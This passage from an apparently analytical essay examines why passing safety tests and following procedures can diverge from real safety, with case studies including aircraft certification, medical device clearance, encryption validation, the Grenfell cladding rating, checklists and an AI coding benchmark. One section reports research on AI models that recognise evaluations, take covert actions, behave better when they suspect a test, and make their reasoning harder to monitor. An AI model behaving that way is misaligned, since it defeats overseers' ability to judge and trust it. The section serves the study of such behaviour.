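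Practice has changed more than the rule on amendments. In August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) approved a smaller version, the 737 MAX 7, through another amended certificate. This time it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and crew warnings, and it required changes to the flight-control software. A 2024 Department of Transportation proposal would require manufacturers to disclose certain safety-critical information to the FAA and keep it up to date. Boeing has also regained some of its delegated powers. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the company is again allowed to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, though these certificates cover individual aircraft, not the approval of a design.

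### Medical devices and their predicates

The FAA had at least examined the original 737, but in American medical device regulation, a chain of comparisons may start from a product that no regulator ever assessed.

Most medical devices of moderate risk reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate device, which is one already legally on the market. Two devices are equivalent if they have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. If only the technology differs, the new device can still be cleared, provided the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the maker supplies data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. For most devices,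 laboratory tests are enough and no clinical trial is needed.

The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to products sold before May 1976, when Congress introduced the system and let existing products stay on sale without a review. Each device in such a chain can be substantially equivalent to the one before it without the last being substantially equivalent to the first, because small differences can add up, as ten successive losses of 3% do. If nobody measured the margin M₀ at the start, we learn little about how safe any device is from knowing that each was about as safe as the last. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court accordingly described the 510(k) process as concerned with equivalence rather than safety.

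In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such chain for DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. The FDA had cleared it without a clinical trial. Its ancestry covered 95 devices over more than five decades and led back to metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, a type that surgeons had largely abandoned in the 1970s. A maker could still use such a hip as a predicate, because a device loses that status only if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds that it breaks the law.

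The ASR XL could shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after a British registry showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. The case is an imperfect test of approval by comparison, because metal-on-metal hips belonged to the highest risk class, which normally requires clinical evidence. Congress had let the FDA clear older types of device in this class through 510(k) until the agency issued an order for each type, and it did not issue the order for these hips until 2016.

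The FDA had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to assess the 510(k) process. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute concluded that clearance could not be a reliable check on safety and effectiveness, because the law based it on equivalence to earlier devices, most of which had never been checked for either. It recommended replacing the process instead of improving it. But it did not conclude that the devices on the market were generally unsafe, and said the information needed to judge this was lacking.

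The FDA declined to abolish the process. It argued that its reviewers could ask for clinical data when a new technology required them, and that it could improve the process within existing law. Supporters also pointed out that well over 99% of clearances had not led to the most serious kind of recall. That is reassuring about the average device, but a recall happens only after somebody notices the harm, and a worn hip implant may take years to cause symptoms.

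Later research suggests that devices may inherit safety problems from their predicates. In a 2023 study in JAMA, Kadakia and colleagues examined devices that had undergone the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of those whose predicates they could identify, 44% had at least one predicate that had also undergone such a recall. Devices with a recalled predicate had about six times the risk of a recall as those without one, though part of this association may arise because some types of device are riskier than others. The same year, the FDA drafted guidance encouraging makers to choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. This would improve the choice of predicates but would not shorten the chains of successive approvals.

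Some comparisons between AI devices and their predicates look weak. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI-based devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate without AI, and in radiology the task that the AI performed often changed along the chain. Software that looks for disease may thus trace its clearance back to software that measures an organ, although the two can fail in quite different ways. The researchers found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. A larger study by Lee and colleagues in JAMA Health Forum (2025) covered 950 AI devices, of which 60 had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed something, but the study could not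 show that the choice of predicate was the cause.

### When the approval covers one exact version

A regulator could avoid drift altogether by approving only the exact version it has examined. American encryption rules come close to this and show the drawbacks.

Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive unclassified data must use cryptographic modules validated under a standard called FIPS 140. A module is the software or hardware that does the encrypting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. An accredited laboratory tests the module, the programme reviews the results, and the certificate names the version tested. If the maker changes the code, the new version is not validated until it too has gone through the programme.

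Suppose the maker of a validated module corrects a flaw in version 1.0 by releasing version 1.1. An agency that installs the correction is safer but no longer complies with the rules, so it can stay compliant only by keeping the version that is open to attack. NIST's policy even treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. This is sensible as a warning against home-made encryption, but it makes little sense for a validated module with one corrected error.

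The problem grows with validation time, which has often exceeded a year. If a module needs two security fixes a year on average and validation takes a year, a newly validated version is already missing two fixes on average. If flaws turn up at random, the chance that it has every fix it needs is e⁻² ≈ 0.14.

Makers also have a reason to leave known errors uncorrected. In 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced that a random-number generator in their validated module did not work. The fix was simple, but they chose not to make it, partly because changing a validated module was so expensive. The error did no harm in this case, since evidently nobody was using the generator, which many experts already suspected of containing a back door for American intelligence.

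The validation programme has responded with shorter routes for changed modules. Changes that do not affect security need little more than paperwork. Under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, a module qualified for partial testing if less than 30% of its security-relevant features had changed. When a change fixes a publicly listed vulnerability, a separate route lets the laboratory concentrate on the fix. To reduce its backlog, the programme has also issued two-year interim certificates after a lighter review, and it is working with industry to automate testing and reporting. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies, went further in January 2025 with a policy that lets providers use updated versions of a validated module so that they do not have to delay security fixes.

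These routes bring back approval by comparison, so small unnoticed losses could add up here too. The programme limits the risk by letting ordinary certificates lapse after five years unless the maker shows that the module meets current guidance. MITRE advised against a fixed time limit for aircraft, but a limit is much easier to justify for encryption software because retesting it costs far less than requalifying an airliner.

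## Tests that are passed without showing safety

The laboratory that validates an encryption module knows exactly which version it examined, but anything it concludes about other versions or conditions is an inference. In all testing, a tester observes a few samples in a particular rig, or a model's answers to particular questions, and somebody infers how the whole class of products will behave in use.

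Statistics can justify part of that inference. If ten ladders of one model all hold 150 kg, the share of weak ladders in the production run could still be about 26%, because ten ladders drawn from such a run would all hold about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a thousand ladders hold, the figure drops to 0.3%. But however many ladders are tested, the results do not show what happens outside the laboratory, where someone leans sideways from a ladder on soft ground. Inferring safety there depends on whether the test covers the ways this kind of ladder fails, and the load test did not cover them for telescopic ladders.

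### A rating for wall linings

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, reached the outside wall and spread over most of the building, killing 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which published its final report in September 2024, found in its first phase that these panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast.

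English law required external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. Government guidance, Approved Document B, described how to achieve this. For buildings over 18 metres high, it recommended that the outer surface be rated Class 0 or, from 2002, Class B in the European system.

A product could earn Class 0 through two small tests. In one, a technician places a 225 mm square of the product against the opening of a small combustion chamber, heats its face for 20 minutes and measures how much hotter the flue gases get than with an inert board. In the other, the technician heats one end of a longer specimen with a radiant panel and records how far flames travel along its surface in ten minutes. The specimen holders cover the edges in both tests. As the Grenfell Tower Inquiry explains, both tests were intended mainly for the linings of internal walls and ceilings, and represent the early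 stage of a fire in a room.

The heating test is much smaller than a fire that sends flames out of a window. In the test, the aluminium skin can shield the polyethylene core, which melts and flows away without igniting. The flue gases then stay cooler, so the panel scores well. As long as the skin survives, the result doesn't show how the core would behave if exposed to fire.

An earlier version of the rating had partly guarded against this. When Class 0 entered the building regulations in 1965, a combustible base qualified only if it was covered by at least an eighth of an inch (3.2 mm) of non-combustible material. The skins of a typical aluminium panel in the late 1990s were 0.5 mm thick. The 1972 regulations removed this option and required makers to test a surface together with anything bonded to it. But the guidance that replaced the detailed regulations in 1985 no longer mentioned testing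 them together, so a reader could conclude that a metal surface was enough.

### What officials knew

The government had many chances to notice that the rating did not suit external walls.

| Year | Evidence | Change to the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Fire climbs all eleven storeys of Knowsley Heights, near Liverpool, over plastic panels described as Class 0 | More barriers inside the wall, Class 0 on both faces of a panel, a general warning about combustible cladding |
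| 1994 | Flames spread to the top of a nine-metre test rig over Class 0 sheeting | None |
| 1999 | A cladding fire at Garnock Court in Scotland kills one person, and a parliamentary committee calls for large-scale tests | A large-scale test becomes an alternative to Class 0 |
| 2001 | A polyethylene-core panel obtains Class 0 and fails a large-scale test | None |
| 2005 | Fire spreads over panels with polystyrene cores at The Edge, a block of flats in Salford | New wording on "filler material" |

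The Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, investigated the 1991 fire. Its investigators apparently took Class 0 to mean non-combustible, so they blamed the lack of barriers inside the wall and did not question the panels. In 1994 BRE scientist Raymond Connolly tested ten complete cladding systems and concluded that small-scale tests alone were an inadequate measure of the danger. The parliamentary committee agreed in 1999 and wanted every cladding system to be either entirely non-combustible or proven in a large-scale test. The government kept Class 0 and added the large-scale test as another option.

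In 2001, BRE built a wall with polyethylene-core panels and lit a fire at its base. The temperature outside the wall passed the failure limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig, and staff stopped the test within six minutes. The same product had obtained Class 0, although it was among the worst in the European tests. Two senior BRE scientists told the inquiry that the result had made clear to them that such panels were unsuitable for tall buildings. Yet in its report to the government, BRE suggested only that the matter might need further consideration. The government did not publish the results, and the inquiry thinks that everyone eventually forgot them.

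Another study, from 2000, compared the British and European ratings. Of 35 products that satisfied Class 0, four fell short of European Class B, including one that reached only Class E, the second-lowest class. The government then accepted either Class 0 or Class B for tall buildings, although the two ratings measured different things. Apparently nobody tried to find out whether the four products were widely used.

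The officials responsible for the guidance, Anthony Burd and Brian Martin, told the inquiry they had believed that polyethylene-core panels would break the law on a tall building even with a Class 0 surface. Earlier editions had warned that combustible cladding might be dangerous even if its surface met the standard. In 2006 Burd and Martin dropped that warning and wrote that "filler material" should be of limited combustibility. They say they meant this to cover panel cores. But they added the phrase late and without consultation, under a heading about insulation, and the department did not explain it publicly before the Grenfell fire. Many builders still thought that a Class 0 surface was enough at any height.

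The inquiry blamed complacency, poor communication between BRE and the government, and, after 2010, political pressure to reduce regulation. It found no evidence that officials had deliberately ignored a danger they understood. Class 0 remained in the guidance until December 2018.

Replacing it with the large-scale test would have kept out the worst panels, but that test had its own limits. A wall failed if the temperature five metres above the fire's opening rose by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within a set 15-minute period. The inquiry found no data to support this criterion. A wall could pass and still let fire spread too fast for the usual policy of telling residents to stay in their flats. Failing the test was therefore good evidence that a wall did not comply with the law, but a wall that passed might not comply either.

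### Dishonest makers and an unsuitable test

The inquiry also found systematic dishonesty among the companies that made the cladding and insulation, so buyers who trusted their claims relied on false information. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed how much worse they burned when bent into the box-like "cassettes" used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large-scale test with the help of fire-resistant boards that it left out of its description of the wall.

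But Class 0 would not have been a suitable test even if makers had been honest. In tests for the government in 2001, BRE found that only four of eleven products sold as Class 0 achieved the rating. Either some makers had misrepresented their products or the tests gave inconsistent results. Better policing could have dealt with the seven failures, but the polyethylene-core panel was one of the four that passed.

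At Grenfell Tower, neither the combustible insulation nor the design of the barriers inside the wall followed the guidance. The inquiry found that the architect, the contractors and the council's building inspectors had all failed in their duties. But experiments at Edinburgh University showed that fire could engulf the panels even with non-combustible mineral wool behind them, so following the guidance on insulation would probably not have removed the main danger.

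### A coding test that wore out

A fire test can become unsuitable when builders apply it to a new kind of wall. Tests of AI models go out of date faster, partly because their questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data.

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the best-known test of programming ability. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and automated checks determine whether it works. OpenAI had helped select the problems in 2024, but in February 2026 it announced that the test had lost its value. The training data of leading models had included some of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. Some checks required details that the problem description never mentioned.

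That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the test. If correct solutions failed all of them, a perfect programmer who had never seen the test would score about 84%. A model that remembered the original solutions could score higher. When OpenAI released the selection, its GPT-4o model solved about a third of the problems, so the faults mattered little. By early 2026 the best models scored about 81%, and faulty problems made up much of the remaining 19%.

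Goodhart's law explains only part of this, because public code can enter the training data without anyone trying to raise the score. New questions help against memorised answers, and the benchmark AIR-BENCH Live is continuously updated for this reason. New questions do not fix faulty checks, which may be the more serious problem for safety. Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, but checks that reject correct answers make it look less capable, so a regulator testing for a dangerous ability could approve a model that has it.

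### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a cladding panel, an AI model may react to being tested. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can judge whether a prompt or transcript comes from a test or from real use, using 1,000 examples drawn from both. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. People and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary conversations.

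These figures measure what models can do when asked, not how often they raise the suspicion themselves. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it in about 13% of transcripts from its automated behavioural tests. In early 2026 Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, briefly examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but because the model remarked so often that it was being tested, Apollo thought little could be concluded without substantial further experiments. Both models are several generations old, and no single figure applies to all tests, since some scenarios are much more artificial than others.

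A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of situations when it does not suspect a test, recognises a share r of tests, and always behaves well when it does. The tester then observes misbehaviour in a share

(1 − r) × m

of cases. If m is 1% and r is 80%, the tester sees 0.2%. Suppose the figure for the next version is 0.05%. The model may have become four times as well behaved, or it may be exactly as bad as before and now recognise 95% of tests.

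In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that thinking this made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests. The same doubt applies to Kaplan's audits of Claude models.

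A model that recognises a test would not necessarily behave badly if it didn't. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent recognition of a test. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model still compared well with its predecessors. This result is better evidence of safety than a clean test score, though it depends on the researchers having found the right signals.

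Most of the other evidence comes from what models write while they work through a problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have more control over what it shows. The institute also says other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring this reasoning. If a future model rarely mentions being tested, the tester may not know whether it failed to notice the test or noticed but didn't write that down.

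### Robust against what?

Regulators still need tests, for example to check that high-risk systems are robust, as the AI Act requires. A robust system is roughly one that keeps working well when conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single test can establish robustness, because the tester must first decide which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which changes.

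What to measure depends on which errors matter most. A filter that selects videos for children should let through as few harmful ones as possible, even if it also blocks many acceptable ones. A shop that uses AI to detect thieves may instead accept false alarms to miss fewer thefts.

The relevant changes can also differ between systems that look similar. Tamponi and colleagues compare two systems that use the same general type of neural network to find disease in medical images. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six methods of deliberately altering an image to cause a wrong diagnosis. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones, to see whether it still worked for a different population. Neither test could replace the other. For example,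 a slide classifier can resist every deliberate alteration and still do badly at a hospital that prepares its slides differently.

European standards bodies have mostly planned requirements that apply to AI in general. Tamponi and colleagues fear that such requirements will leave providers free to choose convenient tests and comply only superficially. They want general standards to set shared principles, and more detailed standards for each field. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar division, because a rate of missed cases acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

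Making tests more specific would make their results more informative, but it would also give people more opportunity to use a test in the wrong place. Class 0 was a fairly specific test for the linings of rooms. It became dangerous when officials applied it to the outside of tall buildings, where it looked just as precise. A detailed standard for one kind of medical software could go wrong in the same way if regulators extended it to a new kind of software because nothing better existed.

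### When an imperfect test still filters

Defenders of imperfect tests reply that such tests at least keep out poor products, and the case of Garnock Court supports this. When BRE later tested panels from the building, they burned so badly that they threatened the test equipment. BRE concluded that the panels would probably never have obtained Class 0, so following the guidance would have kept them off the wall.

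Whether a filter helps depends on who passes. The odds that a product is dangerous change after it passes a test according to

odds after = odds before × b/a

where b is the share of dangerous products that pass and a is the share of safe ones. Suppose one product in five is dangerous, so the odds are 1 to 4. If every safe product passes but only a fifth of the dangerous ones do, the odds fall to 1 to 20, and fewer than 5% of the approved products are dangerous. If a new design lets all the dangerous products pass too, the odds stay at 1 to 4. And if dangerous products pass more easily than safe ones, the test makes matters worse.

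BRE's 2001 results suggest that a careful buyer who insisted on a genuine Class 0 rating could have chosen a more dangerous panel over a safer product. The polyethylene-core panel passed while seven other products failed, and some of those probably burned less fiercely.

A filter also does harm if people stop examining a product once it has passed. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to publish which functions an evaluation covered and which interactions remain untested. That is useful, but every report of the British heating test had to state that the result should not be the only basis for judging the fire hazard, and builders and officials relied on the rating anyway. It would be safer if the rules made a failure enough to reject a product, while a pass only admitted it to further examination.

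In December 2018 the British government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new high-rise homes in England. Most materials in these walls must now reach European Class A2 or better. One of the tests for that class grinds a sample to powder and burns it in oxygen, so a metal skin cannot protect the core. The limit is 3 megajoules per kilogram, and polyethylene releases about 46. The test measures how much fuel the material contains, which does not depend on where the flames start. It does not reproduce a fire on a building, and it excludes some materials that might be safe in a well-designed wall.

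## What checklists and certified procedures achieve

Many standards deal with what people do instead of what a product can withstand. A surgical team must confirm the patient's identity before the first cut, and a pilot who loses both engines must work through a printed list. An inspector can check whether people followed such a procedure, but the protection it gives depends on more than that. In the harm model, c is the share of dangerous occurrences that a requirement prevents. For a procedure, c is roughly a product of three chances:

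c = r × a × e

Here r is the chance that people recognise a situation that calls for the procedure, a is the chance that they then carry out its steps, and e is the chance that the steps prevent the harm. Audits mostly measure a. Doubling a doubles the protection if r and e stay the same, but adds very little if either is close to zero.

### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. Surgical teams use it to confirm the patient's identity and where to cut, give antibiotics in time and count the instruments afterwards. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight cities, some rich and some poor. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*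 (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same kind of comparison at 101 hospitals, using three-month periods. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies, lists the Ontario study as the largest.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | about 106,000 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
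| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Deaths fell by 47% in the eight hospitals, while neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The Ontario study was large enough to narrow the range of effects compatible with its data to between a 20% drop in the odds of death and a 3% rise. That range includes a useful benefit, but not a near-halving of deaths.

Neither study had a control group. Staff at the eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching, and may have become more careful for that reason rather than because of the checklist. In Ontario the risk was lower to begin with, so there was less harm to prevent, and three months may have been too short for teams to change their habits. Lucian Leape, a physician who studied medical errors, wrote in an editorial that many Ontario teams had probably not really used the checklist. The hospitals reported very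 high rates of use, but they had to publish those rates, and a nurse can tick a box even if the team hasn't stopped to talk.

If Leape is right, the true value of a was far lower than reported. If low initial risk is the explanation, teams did use the list, but e was small because they were already doing most of the steps on it. Urbach and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they relied on the hospitals' own reports.

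Other studies have not settled the matter. *Surgical checklists*, an article on human factors, calls the evaluations overwhelmingly positive, whereas *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 25 studies and reaches the conclusion in its title. In one American study of 6,935 patients, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths and the overall infection rate barely changed. That study looked at infections in seven kinds of surgery. With seven independent comparisons, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷), so the result for bowel surgery needs confirmation.

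### A childbirth trial in Uttar Pradesh

A trial of another WHO checklist avoided two of these weaknesses because it had a control group and observers in the delivery room. The Safe Childbirth Checklist contains 28 practices for four moments: admission, just before the birth, the hour after it, and discharge. In *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) matched 120 public health facilities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair for an eight-month programme. Coaches visited each chosen facility about 42 times to encourage staff to use the checklist. They provided no clinical training, money or supplies apart from paper copies of the list. The researchers then recorded what happened to 157,145 mothers and their babies in the week after birth.

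Two months into the programme, staff at the coached facilities carried out 73% of 18 observed practices, compared with 42% at the others. At twelve months, four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. The main outcome combined stillbirth, the death of the mother or baby within a week, and severe complications for the mother. It occurred in 15.1% of births at the coached facilities and 15.3% at the others.

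Childbirth had not changed, and the checklist covered the main causes of avoidable deaths. Compliance and safety had come apart without any ontology shift.

Semrau and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some of the most important practices remained rare. Staff washed their hands properly in only 35% of births. They put 79% of babies against their mother's skin but kept only 19% there for an hour. They measured blood pressure more often, which protects women only if treatment follows, but they did not give more magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents the seizures that dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy can cause. The staff may also have lacked the skill to manage complications, and the hospitals they sent difficult cases to may have provided poor care.

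People may also behave better when someone is watching. The trial had equally little effect at facilities with and without observers, but that is weak evidence against this possibility, because observers attended only about 3% of births.

A later analysis of 3,274 observed births, *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, seems at first to rescue the checklist. Each additional practice was associated with 18% lower odds that the baby was stillborn or died within a week. But coached staff performed 31 percentage points more of the 18 practices, or about 5.6 more per birth. If each one really lowered the odds by 18%, the odds of death at coached facilities should have been

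0.82^5.6 ≈ 0.33

times those at the others. Even the smaller gap at twelve months would imply a reduction of nearly half. The trial found no difference in deaths, so most of the association probably has another cause. Skilled staff may both follow more practices and save more babies, or an emergency may leave no time for the routine steps.

The trial's results are compatible with effects from a 17% reduction in harm to an 18% increase. That range includes the 15% reduction the researchers designed the trial to detect, so the trial does not show that the checklist is useless. The researchers also firmly reject the conclusion that the practices are not worth following, since each has its own supporting evidence. That evidence is a good reason to keep washing hands, but it doesn't show what a practice achieves in a clinic where the next step in the treatment is missing, so e can be high in one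 place and low in another.

### Certified workplaces

Safety certification has a better record than one might expect from these trials. OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary standard for managing workplace health and safety, and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. Certified companies had to have processes for finding and controlling hazards and investigating accidents, but the standard did not require any particular injury rate.

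Safer companies may be more likely to seek certification, so comparing certified companies with uncertified ones could overstate the standard's effect. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, compared certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found that the American workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

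They dealt with this selection in two steps. They first estimated how likely each workplace was to become certified, given its observable features, and matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to do so. Then they compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups. Suppose that certified workplaces go from 4.0 cases per hundred workers to 2.8, and their matches from 4.0 to 3.5. The certified group's rate is then 70% of its old level and the other group's is 87.5%, and

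0.70 / 0.875 = 0.80

so certification gets credit for a 20% reduction, not 30%. These rates are invented, but 20% is also what the study found for all injuries and illnesses. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%.

The comparison over time also controls for lasting differences that nobody measured, such as a cautious workforce, but not for changes that coincide with certification. If a new manager applies for the certificate and also replaces old machinery, the estimated effect of certification includes the effect of the new machinery. BSI, a British standards body that sells certification, says that the research covered roughly 300 certified workplaces and proved the benefit conclusively. A study without random assignment can't support a claim that strong, but the result is still good evidence that certification reduces ordinary injuries.

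A buyer who wants a safe supplier can ignore how much of the difference is due to selection, because certified workplaces are safer on average either way. But it matters a great deal to a government considering compulsory certification. The government could hope for at most the 20%, and perhaps less, because companies forced to apply may do the paperwork and little else, as Ontario's hospitals may have done.

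The reason certification worked better than the childbirth checklist is unclear. Perhaps companies that volunteer for an audit usually have the money and authority to fix what it finds, while a nurse in a rural clinic may be unable to do much about a high blood-pressure reading. The injury data mostly reflect familiar dangers, since a new danger that has not yet hurt many people hardly affects them. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how certified companies handle new dangers.

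### The same emergency, unannounced

Pilots must practise their emergency procedures regularly, and an examiner checks that they respond correctly. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams examined how much these checks show about a pilot's ability to handle emergencies. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave each of them emergencies from their regular training, such as an engine failure on take-off, both in the usual form and in circumstances that differed from the drill.

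*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to emergencies presented in the usual form. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, so an examiner who saw only the usual drills would have passed all of them without seeing these problems.

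The same people flew both versions, so a lack of skill at the controls can't explain the difference. Geven thinks the drills leave out recognition. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail never has to work out what is happening, so r is close to 1 in training and much lower in flight. Surprise may also lower a, even when the pilot has understood the problem. EASA, the European aviation regulator, warns that a startled pilot may abandon a well-learned procedure for the first thing that comes to mind. Both explanations are plausible, and varied, unannounced practice should help in either case.

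Eighteen pilots in a simulator are too few to estimate how often crews would fail in real flights, and some of the unfamiliar versions may have been harder. Still, the experiment supports criticism of the 737 MAX certification, which relied on reaction times suited to test pilots who expected the fault.

### A checklist for 20,000 feet

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), shows that the crew could use little of the prescribed procedure.

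The crew had a checklist for the failure of both engines, but Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet. The company reasoned that its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude, so a double failure would most likely happen there. That makes sense for causes that are about equally likely at any moment of a flight, but about 92% of bird strikes reported in the United States happened below 3,000 feet. Airbus had not considered a version for low altitude, and such checklists were hard to find anywhere in the industry.

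The checklist ran to three pages, and the crew completed about a third of it in just under three minutes. At that pace the whole list would take almost nine minutes. By the checklist's own figures, an A320 without engines descends at about 1,600 feet a minute, so a crew at 20,000 feet has

20,000 / 1,600 = 12.5 minutes

and can finish. A crew at 2,800 feet cannot, however disciplined it is.

Some steps were also impossible to carry out. One called for a speed of 300 knots, so that the airflow could help restart an engine, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike. The first officer could not know that the engines were too badly damaged to restart, so he spent 30 to 40 seconds trying. The instructions for landing on water came at the end, and the crew never reached them. They had been in a separate checklist until 2005, when Airbus merged the two because crews found it hard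 to switch between procedures. The merger removed the need to switch but made the list longer.

The crew had classified the emergency correctly. Both engines had failed, and the NTSB agreed that this was the most suitable checklist they had. Like the telescopic ladder, the event belonged to a familiar category but differed from the usual cases in the way that mattered.

The captain's most useful departure from the checklist was to start the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that generates electricity. He did this about ten seconds after the strike, before he asked for the checklist. The checklist placed this step after the restart attempts, and the crew would not have reached it in time. The unit kept the aircraft supplied with power and preserved the automatic protections against a stall. The checklist included choosing a place to land but gave no method for doing so. The captain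 chose the river because he doubted he could reach a runway and knew that turning towards one would leave him no other option. In later simulations, pilots who immediately turned back reached a runway in 8 of 15 attempts. The only attempt that allowed 35 seconds for understanding the situation failed.

Training had helped, although the crew had never rehearsed this event. US Airways had pilots practise double engine failures from 25,000 feet, always let them restart one engine, and never had them land on water in the simulator. The captain credited more general training in keeping control of the aircraft, managing the situation and landing as soon as it permitted. Both pilots also credited their teamwork training, which let them divide the work with hardly any discussion.

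Improvisation also had drawbacks. The captain meant to keep a safe gliding speed, but under stress he let the aircraft fly too slowly. It came down steeply, and the impact damaged the fuselage. Regulators had approved the A320 for water landings on the assumption that the fuselage would stay mostly intact, which required touching down at an angle of about half a degree. Nobody had tested whether pilots could do this without engines. In simulations after the accident, all the pilots knew what was coming, but only one of 12 attempts succeeded, and an Airbus test pilot flew that one.

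### What carries over to a new situation

The childbirth checklist depended on having the people and supplies to act on what staff found, and the engine checklist depended on altitude, but neither list stated these conditions. The childbirth checklist had little or no effect in an ordinary situation, probably because its conditions did not hold, so a familiar situation is not enough to make a procedure work. A procedure can also work in a new situation if people recognise that it applies and its conditions still hold, neither of which adherence rates measure.

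Some steps depend on fewer conditions than others. Clean hands protect against bacteria that nobody has identified, whereas an antibiotic on the surgical checklist works only while the bacteria are susceptible. Starting the auxiliary power unit provides electricity at almost any altitude, but using the airflow to restart an engine requires enough airspeed. It therefore makes sense to start with the steps that help in most versions of an emergency. The NTSB asked for checklist design guidelines that consider the order of critical items.

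A procedure can also include the conditions under which it applies. The NTSB recommended checklists with "gates", such as an instruction to skip to the landing steps below 3,000 feet. A gate prompts the crew to check whether the checklist still fits, but only for conditions that someone anticipated. After a Swissair jet caught fire in 1998, Canadian investigators found that its smoke checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to complete. The aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew detected the fire. A gate based on time might have helped that crew, even if one based on altitude would not have.

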